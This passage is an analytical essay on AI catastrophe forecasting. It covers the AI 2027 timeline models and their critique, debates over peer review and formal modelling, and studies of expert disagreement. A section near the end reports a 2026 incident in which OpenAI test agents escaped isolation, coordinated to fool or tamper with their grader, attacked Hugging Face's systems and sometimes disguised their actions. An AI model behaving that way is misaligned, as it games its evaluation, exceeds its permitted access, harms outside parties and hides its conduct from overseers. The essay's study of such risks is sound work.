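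Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 uses the human brain to estimate the computing power needed to train an AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which compares several such forecasts, Cotra treated better algorithms as extra computing power and got a median date of 2050. Davidson's model starts from a similar estimate, but assumes that AI progress speeds up as AIs do more of the research. It gave 2040 with Davidson's original settings and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Roodman extrapolated gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

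These models could help a reader estimate the probability of Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build the systems he describes by 2070. But someone could accept Davidson's date and still expect those systems to be harmless.

### How the AI 2027 model works

In April 2025, five writers published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which combined a forecast of this kind with a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. The story has two endings, one in which AIs kill everyone and one that is more hopeful. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander was the blogger who had answered Cowen in 2023. The group also published numerical models of when AIs will be able to do programmers' work and how fast they will improve after that. These models do not cover the killing, which happens only in the story, so *AI 2027* left the same gap as the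 earlier models.

The timeline model predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as an AI that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as a person.

The forecasters began with measurements by METR, a non-profit that gives AIs software tasks and records how long people take to do the same ones. An AI's 80% *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. The forecasters put the best AI's horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025 and assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months. They then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, chose 10 years of work, and another forecaster chose a month and a half.

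They gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve. On that curve, as *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* specifies, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …)

If S is the sum in brackets, then 0.9S is the same sum without its first term, so 0.9S = S − 1 and S = 10. Infinitely many doublings therefore take only 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029.

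| Time horizon | Doublings | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 256 hours (about 1.5 months of work) | 10 | 45 | 29.3 |
| 131 years of work | 20 | 90 | 39.5 |
| 134,000 years of work | 30 | 135 | 43.1 |
| Infinite | Infinitely many | Never | 45 |

If the doubling time is constant, raising the required time horizon from a month and a half to 10 years delays the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by more than two years. On the superexponential curve, the same change adds less than eight months, so the two forecasters' large disagreement about the requirement hardly changes the forecast.

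Every curve in the model also includes the assumption that AIs will speed up AI research, so even the version with a constant doubling time bends upward.

### What titotal found

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025) was the most thorough criticism. Titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, had read both the description of the model and its code, which was about 300 lines long.

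On the superexponential curve, the date when the time horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each later doubling shortens, not on an AI's present ability. A Reddit user demonstrated this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which should require about 36 extra doublings. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and its median was 2035. The forecasters drew the first doubling time at random from a range but kept the 10% fixed. If they had used 5%, the horizon would have become infinite after 90 months instead of 45.

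METR's 11 data points were too few to show which curve was right. titotal fitted the superexponential curve to them, and it predicted an infinite horizon by 2030. Another curve with the same number of adjustable parameters fitted about as well but predicted a horizon of a few months.

The part of the model about AI speeding up research implied, when run backwards, that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped it up by only 3 to 30%.

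Some of the published material also misdescribed the model. A widely shared graph, supposedly of AI 2027's prediction, did not come from the model and instead showed a curve in which each doubling took 15% less time than the last. The write-up of a second, more complicated model described fitting a curve to AIs' scores on a set of research tasks, but the code instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen. At first titotal called this a falsehood, but apologized after finding that a table in the write-up listed those dates.

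Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted several criticisms, promised to correct the graph and paid titotal $500. They dropped one argument for the superexponential curve after titotal showed that it supported the opposite conclusion. But they still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland argued that nobody had data on every factor that mattered, and that it was better to publish the "least bad" model than to leave the guesses in people's heads. He had revised the model before the critique appeared, which moved the median dates to 2029 and 2030.

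One argument for something like an infinite horizon rests on an AI's ability to correct its mistakes. If an AI has a 1% chance each hour of making a mistake that ruins its task, it will finish a 22-hour task about 80% of the time. If it learns to notice and repair 90% of these mistakes, its 80% horizon rises to about 223 hours. At 95% repaired, the horizon is about 446 hours, and at 100% it has no limit. Steady progress in catching mistakes would therefore make each doubling of the horizon easier than the last. However, the final few mistakes may be much harder to catch than the rest, and the argument doesn't justify assuming that each doubling gets 10% easier in particular.

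In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that AIs had reached this stage on software tasks whose results are easy to check. On many other tasks, poor judgement still held them back.

### Whether a journal would have done better

On Marginal Revolution, Cowen called titotal's post excellent and the authors' reply a "non-response". He wrote that he had been saying for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling" and that he saw the episode as vindication.

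The point about formal modelling is odd, because AI 2027 already had a formal model. That model does support Cowen in one way. Titotal could not have found the 10% assumption from the story alone, and identified it only because the forecasters had written it down and published the code.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought Cowen had drawn exactly the wrong lesson about peer review. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He argued that someone had posted a model, an expert in modelling had criticized it in detail, and its authors were fixing it. Mowshowitz agreed with titotal that the model needed more uncertainty and that its estimate of past speed-ups was wrong. But he thought titotal was judging a forecast by the standards of physics, when people have to make decisions about AI whether or not a good model exists.

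In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, the blogger dynomight (2025) took no position on the model but defended how people had criticized it. In dynomight's account of journal publishing, authors write densely and hide their papers' flaws, a few busy referees skim the result, and years later nobody answers a reader's questions. Critics who find an error after publication have little reason to make enemies by insisting on it. Posting an idea quickly and letting anyone attack it may work better now that publishing costs almost nothing.

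One of dynomight's readers answered that machine learning already works largely like this, and thought it worked worse than the rest of computer science. Famous papers attract a lot of criticism, but nobody writes a long post about an obscure one, whereas formal review at least makes some experts read it.

The AI 2027 case fits that objection well. At first titotal planned to ignore the forecast, but examined it because it kept spreading. By then almost a million people had visited the website, and a video about it had millions of views. Few of these visitors and viewers are likely to have read titotal's critique, which was nearly as long as the document it criticized. Titotal knew of people who had based life decisions on the forecast.

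A journal would have been far too slow, however. The critique by titotal appeared eleven weeks after AI 2027. Ngo's paper took more than a year to get from a forum to a conference, and Growiec and Prettner's was rejected seven times before any referee saw it. A journal might have published AI 2027 only after much of the period it forecast had passed.

The AI 2027 team asked for comments before publication and reported that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it. The team chose these reviewers and could ignore their comments, whereas in peer review an editor can refuse to publish until the authors respond.

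Public criticism also missed some mistakes that the forecasters later found themselves. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project reported that they had unknowingly left diminishing returns to software research out of the old model. Improvements tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The forecasters had also found a bug in the code that calculated how much AI would speed up research. titotal had called that calculation unjustified but had not identified the missing diminishing returns. An economist who studies growth probably would have, because diminishing returns to research are a standard part of the subject. A referee would have been less likely to find the bug, since many referees never run an author's code.

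Cowen was therefore right that independent experts needed to review the forecast before it reached a million people, but this didn't require a journal. The team could have paid an economist and someone like titotal to check the model and its code, which would probably have delayed publication by a few weeks.

### How the forecast has fared

The December 2025 model predicted much slower progress. With Lifland's central estimates and the superexponential curve, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two years of the delay came from AI having less effect on research, including the correction for diminishing returns. Another three years came in roughly equal parts from new estimates of the inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments.

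Newspapers reported a large retreat from the AI 2027 forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the articles contained substantial errors. It explains that some of them had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one, and the two can be far apart. The most likely single year for a superhuman coder was 2027, but *Comments on AI 2027* lists the forecasters' medians as 2028, 2030 and 2033. The correction was fair, though the scenario's name made the mistake easy to make.

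*AI 2027* also contained many predictions that people could check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the first year's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, later compared one of the 2026 predictions with the outcome.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
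| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress overall had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. METR's time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run in which events unfold at the pace of AI 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the misdrawn graph that had helped to publicize the forecast.

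By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. At 80%, an event set in April 2027, two years after the story's publication, would happen in October 2027.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) called AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months. That judgement isn't fully independent, because Todd took the 70 to 90% figure from AI 2027's own forecasters. Most other forecasters did badly, however, and superforecasters, whose doubts Cowen had cited against the worriers in 2025, underestimated progress the most. Even Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September.

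The writers' own dates moved back towards their original ones. They now used a slightly different milestone, an "automated coder" so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

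Then METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was multiplying the rate of progress by 1.7, a level AI 2027 had forecast for five months later. They now think an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

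Their revised model had given less than a 4% chance to such a large speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. The December revision had lowered the estimate of AI's early contribution to research, partly by correcting real mistakes, and on this point the original story now looks more accurate. The old model's errors may have offset something it left out. If a referee had made the forecasters fix those errors, the model would have improved, but the forecast might have become less accurate.

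METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But if the estimate is roughly right, titotal's criticisms of the curve were sound and AI 2027 was still right to take that year seriously. A good forecasting record on revenue and coding is also weak evidence about whether AIs will kill anyone, because someone who expects powerful AI to be safe could have made all the same predictions.

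### Cowen on the end of the research paper

While the forecasters were revising their dates, Cowen was losing interest in the kind of publication he had asked them for. In March 2026 he released a monograph online, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*, which readers can download or ask an AI version questions about. In it he argues that marginalism, the tradition in economics that explains choices by the value of one more unit of something, will decline, and that machine learning offers new ways to understand complex systems.

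*Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, used the AI version of the book to argue with it. Cowen had presented language models as a new way of understanding language, but the blogger objected that nobody understands how the models work. The AI version conceded that they might be "more telescope than Newtonian mechanics", meaning that they let people see more without explaining it. The blogger concluded that Cowen had given up on understanding the world and was waiting for machines to take over. The AI version called this "not entirely unfair", which is weak support, because chatbots often agree with whoever is questioning them. The objection is still a good one, because in 2023 Cowen wanted to see the "interlocking pieces" behind a prediction, and a system that predicts well without showing its reasons doesn't provide them.

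Economists and other social scientists were already arguing about Cowen's career. Past Speaks' *LLMs are Why Everyone Is Arguing About Tyler Cowen Right Now* (2026) reported that some academics saw him as the scholar of the future, who reaches far more people through blogs and podcasts than through journals and writes partly for AI readers. Others thought his prestige let him influence public debate while avoiding peer review.

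In May Cowen predicted that AI would replace the research paper. He imagined an economics paper with one button that updates it with the latest data and another that reruns the results under five other plausible sets of assumptions. Eventually an AI "meta-paper" would answer any question about its subject. According to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen is imagining that AI will kill the research papers* (2026), Cowen ended by calling it funny and tragic that some people were "still obsessed with writing and publishing 'papers.'" The blogger complained that Cowen imagined only more of today's research and left no room for new questions or theories.

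On his podcast in late 2025, Cowen was still telling people worried about AI to write papers and submit them for peer review. The two positions conflict on journals, but under both, readers should be able to see and change a model's assumptions. The AI Futures Project's website already lets visitors do this with the timeline model, so it is closer to Cowen's meta-paper than anything people worried about AI have published in a journal.

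Somebody would still need to check a meta-paper. Refine, the AI refereeing service that Cowen discussed in 2025 and 2026, could remove two of the main objections to peer review, because it can comment quickly and review obscure papers as readily as famous ones. Such a tool might well have detected before publication that AI 2027's graph used 15% where its model used 10%, or that the code ignored the fitted curve. It would have been harder to determine whether each doubling really gets easier. Neither a human referee nor software could have looked up the answer in 2025, and two experienced modellers who studied the same 11 data points disagreed.

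## Whether a formal model would add evidence

A formal model contains no observations unless its author puts them in. Modeling an economy in which AIs kill everyone does not reveal a new fact about AI. Yet economists often change their minds after seeing a model, and Cowen expected models to help with AI risk too. Some of his critics thought a model would only be its author's opinions written in symbols.

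### The case for a model

Cowen never set out his reasons for wanting a model as a single argument, but they amount to something like this:

1. The author of an essay can rely on an assumption without stating it, while the author of a model has to write it down.
2. A derivation shows whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.
3. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones the conclusion depends on.
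4. A model makes predictions that can turn out wrong.
5. So people would judge the risk of AI catastrophe better if they had a model of it.

The claim about hidden assumptions has good support in this dispute. Titotal found the fixed 10% in the AI 2027 timeline model because the forecasters had published their code. But authors can only write down the assumptions they know they are making. The forecasters and their most thorough critic both left out diminishing returns to research without noticing.

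Checking that a conclusion follows from its premises is useful, but the check is easy to pass. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that every p(doom) measures someone's confidence, and that the theory behind such numbers requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 1% and someone who puts it at 99% can both meet that requirement.

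Knowing which assumptions matter is more useful, though the answer may hold only within one model. Patience makes an AI more dangerous in Saklakov's model of takeover and safer in Thompson's. Comparing the two shows that the effect of patience depends on whether people can still shut the AI down. Neither model shows this alone, which is a good reason to want a literature of such models.

The claim about predictions is the weakest. Researchers can now test the predictions of van der Weij and colleagues' models of training, but most models of catastrophe predict nothing that anyone could observe beforehand. In the LessWrong discussion of *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a user who had offered $300 for a model of self-improvement suggested testing it against the past instead. The modeller would work out what kinds of improvement curve would multiply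 an AI's abilities many times over in a short period, first on fixed hardware, then for an AI that can buy more, and then for one that invests in better chip factories, at the rising cost the industry has actually faced. The modeller would then check whether the model implied that a self-improving AI should have destroyed humanity in 1982.

This is a serious test, despite the joke. Programs that improve themselves a little have existed for decades without taking off, so a model in which every such program takes off must be wrong. Few of the models offered to Cowen have had to pass a test like this.

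### When a derivation should change someone's mind

Standard probability theory assumes an ideal reasoner who already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so such a reasoner can't learn anything from a proof. People can learn from one because they can accept several premises for years without noticing what the premises imply together.

Suppose a reader gives 80% to a set of premises about AI and 20% to the conclusion that AI will take over, and has never seen any connection between them. The reader's beliefs are then as follows:

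| | Takeover | No takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Premises true | 16% | 64% |
| Premises false | 4% | 16% |

Now someone proves that the premises imply a takeover. The 64% case is then impossible, and the other three add up to 36%. If the proof gives no reason to favour any of those three over the others, the reader divides each by 0.36. The probability of a takeover rises to 20/36, or 56%, and confidence in the premises falls to 16/36, or 44%. The reader has learned no new fact about AI, but should still change both estimates substantially. The premises lose support because they imply something the reader thought unlikely.

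The same proof affects other readers differently.

| Reader | Premises, before and after | Takeover, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the premises but hasn't seen what follows | 80%, 44% | 20%, 56% |
| Already knows what follows | 80%, 80% | 85%, 85% |
| Doubts both | 5%, 0.05% | 1%, 1.05% |

A derivation therefore helps most when the result is surprising and the reader already finds the premises believable. The result of the blogger's market economy with an option to kill everyone is unsurprising, since most people see it coming as soon as they hear that the AI can take everything at no cost. Ely and Szentes's result is more surprising. Few readers would guess that people would still end up with nothing even with a very precise signal of how much machines copy themselves, so an economist who accepts the set-up has learned something.

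A reader also needs some reason to apply the result to the real world. The philosopher and economist Robert Sugden discussed this problem in "Credible Worlds" (2000), using Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of people on a checkerboard and moved anyone who had too few neighbours of the same kind. The board usually ends up sharply divided, even if everyone is content to be in a local minority. Sugden thought it reasonable to suspect that something similar happens in real cities. In his view, a model describes an imaginary world, and we can reason from it to the real one if it seems like a world that could exist, as the world of a realistic novel does.

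Goldstein's model of war between people and an AI is fairly credible in this sense, because human enemies often fail to reach bargains that would leave both better off. A model economy in which an attack uses no resources, destroys nothing and never fails is much less credible, unless the reader already believes an AI will be that far ahead of everyone else.

### The case against a model

The critics' argument also has several parts:

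1. A modeller has enough free choices to reach almost any conclusion.
2. In a model of AI catastrophe, the author puts the conclusion in by hand.
3. Some true claims about the future could not have been modelled beforehand.
4. So a model of AI catastrophe would not be evidence for it, and the lack of a model is not evidence against it.

Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, made the complaint about free choices against his own field in "Chameleons", a paper on the misuse of theoretical models. He uses "theoretical cherry-picking" to mean choosing assumptions to produce a desired result. He calls a model a chameleon when people use its conclusion as advice about the real world but respond to challenges to its assumptions by saying that it is only a model. He recommends comparing a model's assumptions with what we know about the world before taking its result seriously.

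A formal model is evidence only to the extent that something other than its author's wishes determines its inputs and assumptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance, and that a determined modeller has a 95% chance of producing a model that ends in catastrophe if AI is dangerous and a 90% chance if it is safe. Seeing such a model should raise the reader's estimate only to 10.5%. If the modeller has to use measured inputs and fix the assumptions before working out the result, and this lowers those chances to 60% and 20%, the same conclusion should raise the estimate from 10% to 25%.

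The complaint that the author puts the conclusion in by hand is fair to the blogger's takeover model, as the blogger more or less admitted, but not to Goldstein's, in which both sides would prefer peace and may fight anyway. In a sense, the assumptions of every valid argument already contain its conclusion, but people can still find the conclusion surprising, as most do when they learn who pays the bread tax.

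A model with invented inputs can also be useful without being a forecast. "Economic Models as Analogies" (2014), by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler, argues that economists often use a model as they would use a past case, judging how closely it resembles the problem at hand. This explains why economists can keep several conflicting models without thinking that all but one must be false.

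Their account fits the AI dispute, where people on both sides already relied on analogies. Cowen compared AI to the printing press, and Erik Hoel compared it to the arrival of *Homo sapiens* among other human species. A model's advantage is that its features are stated explicitly, so a critic can say which of them AI shares. Its disadvantage is that the case is imagined, and imagined cases can't show how often something happens, just as a doctor can't learn how often a symptom is serious by imagining a hundred patients.

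The third claim comes from another commenter in the LessWrong discussion, who imagined someone ten million years ago asking for a mathematical model of how the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. (Humans and chimpanzees in fact descend from a common ancestor.) The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend of chimpanzees killing increasing numbers of sloths. Anyone worried about the sloths would have had to tell speculative stories about apes inventing weapons. Yet ground sloths died out on the American mainland within a few thousand years of people spreading there. On some Caribbean islands they survived thousands of years longer, until people arrived.

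The example shows that a claim can be true without a model, but not that anyone should have been confident in it. An observer who singled out one family of apes from all the mammals then alive, and gave the sloths a 90% chance of being wiped out by it, would have been right by luck.

Part of the story could also have been modelled. Suppose that sloths can increase by at most 2% a year and a new predator kills 3% of them a year. The population then shrinks by 1% a year, and a million sloths are gone in about 1,400 years. That calculation requires no knowledge of spears. It shows what would happen if such a predator appeared, but not which animal it might be or whether one will ever appear. Most of the economic models of AI takeover are conditional in the same way.

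A commenter on the effective altruism forum's copy of *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* objected to modelling of any kind, arguing that nobody knew which technologies AI research would lead to, whether they would end in AGI, or what an AGI would want initially or later on. The commenter therefore considered any mathematics at this stage a "pretense of knowledge", even more sterile than arguing over whether the probability of doom is 1%, 10% or 99%, and thought researchers should explore the technology and stay alert to its risks.

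The phrase recalls Friedrich Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture, in which he accused economists of imitating the physical sciences and claiming more precision than their subject allowed. But he thought the great advantage of mathematics was that equations can describe the general character of a pattern even when nobody knows the numbers. Ely and Szentes's theorem meets that standard because it holds for any imperfect signal. A claim that the risk is 5.1% comes closer to the false precision Hayek objected to, though Carlsmith himself stressed how uncertain that figure was.

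The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar criticism of such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They describe the estimates as speculation made to look rigorous through "pseudo-quantification". They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but point out that governments must choose among risks and give little attention to some, such as alien invasion.

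The critics are therefore right that the lack of a model is poor evidence against a catastrophe. But they go too far if they say that no model could be evidence for one, because whether a model is evidence depends on how much its inputs are based on measurement.

### What climate and COVID models rest on

Cowen's comparison with climate change and COVID makes sense as a description of good practice but is less fair as a complaint about AI researchers, because modellers in those two fields had much more to start from.

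Climate modellers start from physics that laboratories can check. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps almost 4 extra watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, which would warm the planet by a little over 1°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air also holds more water vapour and ice melts, and climate scientists put the total warming at roughly 2.5 to 4°C. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about clouds. Scientists also have long temperature records, so they can compare old projections with what happened.

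Epidemiologists had no equally exact laws, but they had past epidemics and a steady supply of new cases. If each infected person infects three others when nobody is immune, an epidemic starts to shrink once more than two thirds of people are immune, since each case then leads to fewer than one more. In early 2020 researchers could estimate how many people each case would infect from the growth in cases, and revise the estimate every week. They were much less able to predict how people would behave. Some of the best-known early projections described what would happen if nobody took precautions. People did take them, so nobody could test those projections directly.

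*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* uses asteroids to explain why data can settle some disputes about rare disasters. Suppose one astronomer expects an impact of a certain size every 100 years and another expects one every 10,000 years. They then find traces of 100 such impacts over the past million years. If each had started with about as much confidence as a single recorded impact would justify, the first would now expect one about every 9,900 years and the second one every 10,000, so where they started hardly matters. Two people who disagree about whether AIs will have dangerous goals have no comparable record to make them converge.

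| | What modellers can rely on | What they can check repeatedly | Weakest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Physics of heat and gases | Temperatures | Costs of severe warming |
| COVID | How infections spread by contact | Cases and deaths | How people respond |
| AI catastrophe | Parts of economics and learning theory | AI abilities, training experiments, smaller incidents | Whether an AI could overcome people who resist it |

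The economics of climate change is a closer match for AI. To calculate what warming will cost, economists need to know how much damage 5°C of it would do, and nobody has observed a modern economy under those conditions. In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck argued that the standard models' descriptions of damage had no foundation in theory or data. He added that the models revealed almost nothing about the possibility of a catastrophe, which might matter most. Equations, peer review and a large literature had therefore not given economists good evidence on the question most like the one about AI.

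### Eight weeks of argument

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, looked for evidence that would bring the two sides closer to agreement. They had already run a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side persuaded the other much.

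The follow-up study took place in April and May 2023, just as Cowen was asking for models. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 worriers were specialists recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worrier 31.

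| Median estimate | Sceptics | Worriers |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction or another severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

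The estimates moved only slightly, and little of that movement came from the debate. Of the six worriers who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The two groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of AIs would not count. The two groups nearly agree when the question also includes harms such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being, and covers 1,000 years (last row of the table).

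Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, were not strong cruxes.

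The two groups were mostly waiting for different evidence. Worriers would respond most to news about alignment research. Sceptics would respond to new lethal technologies and to demonstrations of AIs seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, much like the reader in the earlier example who doubts both the premises and the conclusion, and whose view hardly changes after seeing a proof.

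The study doesn't show directly whether a formal model would work better, because nobody compared a model's effect with an essay's. It also had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so some stubbornness was to be expected. But the earlier tournament did not select superforecasters for their doubts about AI, and they were no easier to persuade. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that a model with invented inputs would have persuaded many sceptics.

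Still, Cowen's advice is supported by the finding that each group considered it highly informative whether its own peers would change their minds. If sceptics trust other sceptics, convincing a few respected referees might achieve more than another essay addressed to everyone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, sceptics got something close to the demonstration they had asked for. OpenAI was testing its AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

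The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would also check how they got those answers, so they organized large joint projects to fool the grader or tamper with it. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. Agents took part even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, an agent had disguised what it was doing, always on a small scale.

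Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR said the report noted any omission important to its conclusions.

The incident bears most directly on the step Carlsmith called Power-Seeking. Nobody had told these agents to seek access to another company's computers. They sought it because it would help them pass a test, as instrumental convergence predicts. Roberts had objected in 2023 that a chatbot is "not going to have desires", and whether or not these agents had any, they behaved as if passing the test mattered more than the rules. The incident also gives some support to Alignment Difficulty, since OpenAI did not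 intend this behavior. But the Power-Seeking premise requires more than $1 trillion of damage from systems in use, and these agents were taking a test and caused no damage on that scale.

The incident is much less informative about Disempowerment. The agents were trying to get a good score, and nobody had to defend civilization against them. The incident also doesn't meet the full condition used as a crux in the forecasting study, which was that an AI could acquire resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown.

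Readers should update by different amounts. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% thinks such an incident is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. That estimate should rise to about 0.36%. A worrier at 20% who expected incidents like this in either case, and thinks this one only 1.1 times as likely if catastrophe is coming, should rise to about 22%. The gap between them is then slightly wider in percentage points, even though the sceptic's estimate has tripled.

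Scott Alexander replied to Cowen's reaction in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. As Alexander presented it, Cowen took some comfort from how little harm the agents had done. Alexander compared this to a patient with early-stage cancer who has only a mild cough so far and decides that cancer can't be so bad. He argued that the incident had shown that AIs will sometimes attack people's computers, and that we already know that hacking can do great harm and that AIs keep improving.

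Alexander is right that a mild first case is weak reassurance, but his comparison with cancer assumes more than he has shown. Doctors know how cancer progresses because they have seen many patients, while nobody knows whether incidents like this one grow into a catastrophe or remain ordinary cybercrime. More data may help with the earlier steps. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them and to investigate the motives behind the worst ones and how training produced those motives. A modeller could use such records to replace some guesses about AIs' goals with estimates.

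### Agnosticism and the burden of proof

Two weeks before he asked for a model, Cowen gave a reason to doubt that anyone could write a good one. In his March 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, he called for "radical agnosticism" about AI, "where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", because nobody had foreseen what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring. He also suspected that people who argue about the distant future talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything goes wrong than how a complicated world keeps working. That is plausible, and it is a good reason to prefer a model, because its author also has to specify what happens when things go well.

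Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that Cowen had committed the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would know what to expect, and nobody would find that reassuring. Alexander looked for a better version of the argument and considered three:

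- Inventions almost never kill everyone, so AI probably won't. But someone else could point out that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, and Cowen had not explained why inventions were the better comparison.
- Extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so it has a 1% chance. But anyone can lengthen the list by inventing more things that friendly aliens might want, and the ship doesn't become safer as a result.
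- Nobody has proved that AI is dangerous, so we should assume that it isn't. Early in the COVID pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, and it was spreading between people.

All three replies succeed, but Alexander's own rule has a similar weakness. He wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. That rule gives the starship a 50% chance of being hostile. But if the possibilities are hostile, friendly and empty, and we treat all three alike, the chance that it is hostile is one third. Someone who is completely ignorant therefore has to decide how to divide up the possibilities before they can assign a probability.

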